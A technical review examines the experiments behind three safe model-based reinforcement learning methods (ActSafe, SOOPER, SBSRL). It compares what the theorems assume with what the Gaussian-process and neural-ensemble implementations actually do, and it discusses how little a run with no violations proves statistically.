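The theorems for ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL apply to algorithms that no computer can run exactly. The experiments in the three papers keep the structure of these algorithms but replace the parts that couldn't be computed. The tests closest to the theory use GPs on a simulated pendulum and cart.

### Ten episodes with a Gaussian process

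After the agent had explored each system for ten episodes, As and colleagues had it plan a swing-up with the model it had learned. The cart had its usual cost and budget of 0.75. The pendulum incurred a cost whenever its angular velocity exceeded 6, and its budget was zero. For comparison, they ran OpAx, which has no safety constraint, and a version of ActSafe that plans with the mean prediction μ_n alone.

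ActSafe incurred no cost while it explored, and the other two agents broke the constraint. However, ActSafe's final swing-up earned less reward than theirs.

The agent simulated each plan 30 times, drawing every next state at random from a normal distribution with mean μ_n and standard deviation σ_n, and took the highest cost among the 30 runs as the worst case instead of searching for the worst model. These runs can stay far inside the confidence set. Suppose σ_n is 0.01 at each of 100 steps and the prediction errors add up. With β_n = 7.4, a model at the edge of the set is off by 0.074 in the same direction at every step and ends up 7.4 away from the mean prediction. Independent draws partly cancel each other, so their sum has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and the largest of 30 such sums is typically about 0.2.

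The planner, iCEM, tries many random sequences of actions and refines the best ones. It subtracts a large penalty from a plan's score if the plan exceeds the budget, but it can still return such a plan if it finds nothing better.

The pendulum's budget of zero also conflicts with the theorem. Under Gaussian noise, no policy can meet that budget, so no safe seed exists. A policy can meet it if there is no noise, but then the sample-complexity bound doesn't apply because it divides by σ_w.

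So the safety proof doesn't cover these ten episodes, even though the model is a GP. They do show that planning with some allowance for uncertainty kept the agent safe where planning with the mean didn't.

### The same tasks with sampled models

Vignola and colleagues ran SBSRL on both tasks with five random seeds and compared it with ActSafe and with an agent that applies the constraint only to the mean prediction. SBSRL met the constraint in every episode and came close to the optimal reward. The mean-prediction agent violated the constraint in both tasks.

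The printed constraints differ from those of As and colleagues. The pendulum's cost is its angular speed, with a limit of 6, and the cart's cost is its distance from the middle, with a limit of 1.5. The limit of 6 presumably applies to each step. It can't apply to the total over an episode, because at 20 steps per second, turning the pendulum through half a circle takes speeds that add up to at least 63. A limit on each step would be stricter than a limit on the expected total.

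SBSRL's theorem requires the agent to draw complete random functions once and keep them. The main experiments instead use step-by-step draws, as in ActSafe's tests, and Vignola and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover these draws. They therefore compared three ways of sampling, each with 30 models and five seeds.

| | Pendulum: final reward | Cart: final reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
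| Functions drawn once from the prior | −190.3 | −274.8 | none |
| New functions drawn from the updated GP every episode | −195.6 | −275.1 | small, cart only |
| Independent draws at every step | −185.5 | −274.8 | none |

For the cart, the largest violation under the second method averaged 0.0254 over the seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0568, as would happen if one seed exceeded the limit by 0.127 and the other four never did. The shortcut therefore did no visible harm on these two tasks.

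Even the first method only approximates the algorithm in the theorem. Its functions are approximate draws, it uses 30 models, far fewer than the theorem requires, and its planner again uses fixed penalties instead of strict constraints.

Vignola and colleagues also used experiments to choose the minimum uncertainty for exploration, which they kept constant. If they set it too high, no safe plan could meet it, and the agent soon dropped the requirement and pursued only reward. If they set it very low, the agent learned more slowly.

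### What the neural-network versions replace

GPs become too slow for large data sets, so all three groups also built versions with ensembles, which are sets of neural networks that learn the same task from different random starting values. The networks usually agree where data are plentiful, so the agent uses their disagreement as σ_n.

| In the theorems | In the neural-network versions | What no longer follows |
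|---|---|---|
| GP with a proven width β_n | Spread of an ensemble's predictions | The true system lies in the confidence set |
| Worst model, derived penalty or enough sampled models | Tuned penalty (ActSafe, SOOPER) or five networks (SBSRL) | The predicted cost is an upper bound |
| Exact solution of the planning problem | Gradient steps towards an approximate solution | Every policy passes the safety test before it runs |
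| Known cost and reward | Learned cost and reward (SOOPER, SBSRL) | The agent scores a predicted run correctly |
| Safe seed or safe prior policy | Warm-up data, recorded data or a simulator | The first episode is safe |

The row on unknown costs and rewards is the easiest to repair, because Wendl and colleagues extend their theory to cover them by adding a margin for the error in each. The first row is the hardest, because the other safety arguments depend on it. Vignola and colleagues say that their neural-network version is a heuristic and that the GP theorems don't apply to it.

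ActSafe's practical version also differs after exploration. The agent maximises the reward under an optimistic model and keeps learning from new data, rather than settling on the policy with the highest guaranteed reward.

### Learning to navigate from images

In Safety-Gym's simulated tasks, a robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. The agent in As and colleagues' experiments received only camera images. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps with a cost budget of 25, and training took 5 million steps. The policy network had 750,000 parameters, far more than a method that certifies individual parameter settings could handle.

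For the first 200,000 steps (200 episodes, or 4% of the training), the agent collected data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. Every competing algorithm had the same phase, which As and colleagues compare to a supervised trial period. It takes the place of the safe seed, but any violations during it don't count.

After the warm-up, ActSafe broke the constraint much less than three other algorithms on all tasks with a simple point robot, across ten seeds. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA, an earlier model-based method, which incurred much higher costs. With a four-legged robot, ActSafe stayed safe and again earned somewhat less reward than LAMBDA. As and colleagues left out the box-pushing task for this robot because all the competing algorithms had failed at it.

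On harder versions of three of the tasks, which gave fewer rewards along the way, ActSafe learned much better than an agent that only pursued reward, but it broke the constraint once. A theorem that holds with probability 1 − δ would allow an occasional failure like this, but no theorem bounds the probability of failure here.

In another test, a humanoid robot had to walk through a field of poles, with a cost for hitting a pole or falling. ActSafe had far fewer violations than OpAx and earned a similar reward.

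### Simulated robots and a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested whether SOOPER could improve a cautious prior policy, trained in an inaccurate simulator, without becoming unsafe. They trained prior policies on altered versions of five simulated systems, including the cart, a walking humanoid and a race car, then let the agent learn on the original systems. The altered versions differed in properties such as pole length, friction and motor strength. The altered version of the race car left out the interaction between tyres and ground.

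Over five seeds, SOOPER met the constraint throughout learning in every task, and its reward was at least as high as that of any competing algorithm that also met the constraint. Wendl and colleagues estimated a policy's expected cost by averaging the undiscounted cost of 128 runs. The theorem bounds the discounted cost, which can't be larger than the undiscounted cost, so their test is stricter than the theorem for the same budget.

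SOOPER also stayed safe when it controlled the cart from small greyscale images, and when its prior policy came from 2 million recorded steps of a navigation task.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and hitting a tyre incurred a cost equal to the kinetic energy of the impact. The prior policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. Over five seeds, SOOPER roughly doubled the prior policy's reward and kept the measured cost within the budget. In a second version, the prior policy came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving. SOOPER improved on this policy too and again stayed within the budget.

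Vignola and colleagues repeated the race-car experiment with SBSRL, running 75 episodes for each of three seeds. They first trained the ensemble on 25,000 steps of driving by a safe but slow policy. The cost budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. SBSRL obtained more reward than the initial policy and stayed within the budget, while an agent that averaged the networks' cost predictions incurred higher costs.

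SBSRL was also compared with SOOPER on five simulated tasks. Each algorithm ran five times from each of five separately trained initial models, for 25 runs per task. SBSRL met the constraint in every episode and earned more reward than the competing agents that stayed safe.

This comparison is not an independent replication of SOOPER, because As and Krause co-wrote all three papers. The groups also share the race-car setup and much of the software design.

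### What each part contributes

Allowing for uncertainty in the predicted cost has the clearest effect. Without this allowance, the agent became unsafe in both sets of GP experiments, and its costs rose on the race car. When Wendl and colleagues increased the uncertainty penalty for the cart, SOOPER met the constraint more reliably but earned lower rewards.

The choice of optimisation method also affected safety in experiments by As and colleagues. ActSafe uses a log-barrier method, which adds a penalty that grows without limit as a policy approaches the budget. With exact gradients, this method never leaves the set of policies that pass the safety test, but gradients estimated from sampled runs are noisy and possibly biased. ActSafe repeatedly broke the constraint when As and colleagues switched to an augmented Lagrangian method, which raises the penalty only after a violation.

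But Vignola and colleagues used an augmented Lagrangian method for their neural-network version of SBSRL, and the agent stayed safe. SBSRL and ActSafe also differ in their inputs, their models and how they account for uncertainty, so ActSafe may need the log barrier even if not every agent does.

Another experiment supports the idea that a safety constraint can speed up exploration. On the cart task that gives a reward only when the pole is up and the cart is near the middle, ActSafe learned enough in 1 million exploration steps, while OpAx needed 1.25 million. According to As and colleagues, OpAx spent part of its time in unsafe regions that the task doesn't require. The safe set contained the useful states in this task, so the advantage would disappear in one where the best route passes through states that the agent can't certify as safe.

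SOOPER's experiments separate safety from learning, much as its proofs do. When Wendl and colleagues kept the takeover rule but replaced the planner with a standard algorithm for constrained problems, the agent stayed safe but learned more slowly. In another test, they kept the rule but no longer ended simulated runs at a takeover. The agent got no signal that its plans would trigger the prior policy, and it kept incurring high costs. With the usual planner, takeovers became rarer as training went on.

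The prior policy also helps the agent find the goal. Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the target in a navigation task and used a policy for the larger target as the prior. SOOPER learned the new task, but agents that trained their main policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes. A backup policy that only braked kept the robot safe but slowed learning.

Finally, Wendl and colleagues disturbed each action by a random amount of up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. SOOPER stayed safe in all tasks. They take this as agreement with their safety theorem, which they say can cover very general noise. However, the theorem's penalty relies on Gaussian noise. The test also barely tests the gap in the takeover rule, because that gap matters most when a single step can suddenly raise the expected cost, and a small change to one action usually has a mild, gradual effect.

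### Is an ensemble's uncertainty reliable?

A GP's σ_n grows predictably as inputs become less similar to the data, but the disagreement among an ensemble's networks need not. The networks have the same structure and training data, so they can all make similar wrong predictions on inputs far from that data.

Wendl and colleagues report that ensembles gave reliable uncertainty estimates in practice. Their evidence, that the agents stayed safe and learned well, is indirect. An overconfident ensemble could produce the same results if the policies stay well within the budget, or if the tuned penalty happens to offset the overconfidence.

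A direct test would count how often the true next state falls within the predicted band, as Tonini and colleagues did for GPs. The test data would also have to come from just outside the region the agent knows, which is possible in a simulator because the experimenter can place the system in any state.

Some of the risk comes from the ensemble's limited size. Suppose the true system were like a sixth member of an ensemble of five, as likely as any other to give the highest cost for a policy chosen in advance. The real cost would then exceed all five predictions with probability 1/6. The probability would fall to 5% with 19 members and to 1/31 with 30. A cost above every prediction may still be within the budget, but an agent that maximises reward tends to move close to the budget. It also tends to select policies whose costs the whole ensemble underestimates.

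An ensemble of five also gives only a rough estimate of spread. If the predictions are normally distributed, a standard deviation computed from five of them is typically off by about a third.

Vignola and colleagues varied the ensemble size on the cart task, with 25 seeds. Five networks were enough to stay safe. Larger ensembles stayed further from the budget and earned slightly less reward, as one would expect if each added network can only make the safety test stricter.

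### Ten episodes against the worst case

ActSafe explored the pendulum and cart for ten episodes, while its theorem requires about 6×10¹⁷ episodes for the earlier example with a linear kernel. The two numbers are consistent because n* must be large enough for the worst system that meets the theorem's assumptions.

The swing-up tasks are probably much easier than that. A small error in the predicted angle usually changes the later cost only a little.

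The experiments suggest that n* is far too high for these systems, but they don't provide a better number for other systems. As and colleagues also didn't compute the best reachable policy, so the experiments don't show that ten episodes brought the reward within ε of that policy's, which the theorem guarantees after n* episodes. The safe agent's lower reward could be due to incomplete exploration, but an agent that is allowed to break the limit can also earn more.

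Fast learning is also no evidence for the safety guarantee, whose proof doesn't involve n*.

### What a clean record leaves open

The theorems bound the probability that anything goes wrong during an entire learning run, so checking the bound requires counting whole runs. If none of k independent runs contains a violation, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

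| Runs without a violation | Failure probability could still be |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | 5% |

SBSRL's race-car test had three runs, SOOPER's had five, and the largest comparisons had 25 per task. Those 25 runs are not fully independent, because groups of five shared an initial model.

A test of 25 runs can easily miss failures that would matter. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt a million times with too small a norm bound and measured an average failure rate of 0.86%. At that rate, 25 runs would show no failure about 80% of the time. A million runs is practical for a problem with one variable, but not for a race car.

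The estimates of expected cost have a similar weakness. As and colleagues averaged 50 episodes in Safety-Gym. Suppose a policy has a cost of 20 in 99% of episodes, but in the other 1% the robot gets stuck in a hazard and incurs a cost of 1,000. Its expected cost is 29.8, which exceeds the budget of 25. But there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 episodes contains the rare event, in which case the policy appears safe. With the 128 episodes that Wendl and colleagues used, the chance of missing it is still 28%.

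Averaging over seeds can hide a violation that occurred in one run. For the race car, Vignola and colleagues plot the mean cost over three seeds alongside the budget of 15. If two runs had no collisions, the third could have a collision with a cost of 45 without the mean exceeding the budget. For the GP experiments, they also report the largest violation in any evaluation run, which makes a single bad run visible.
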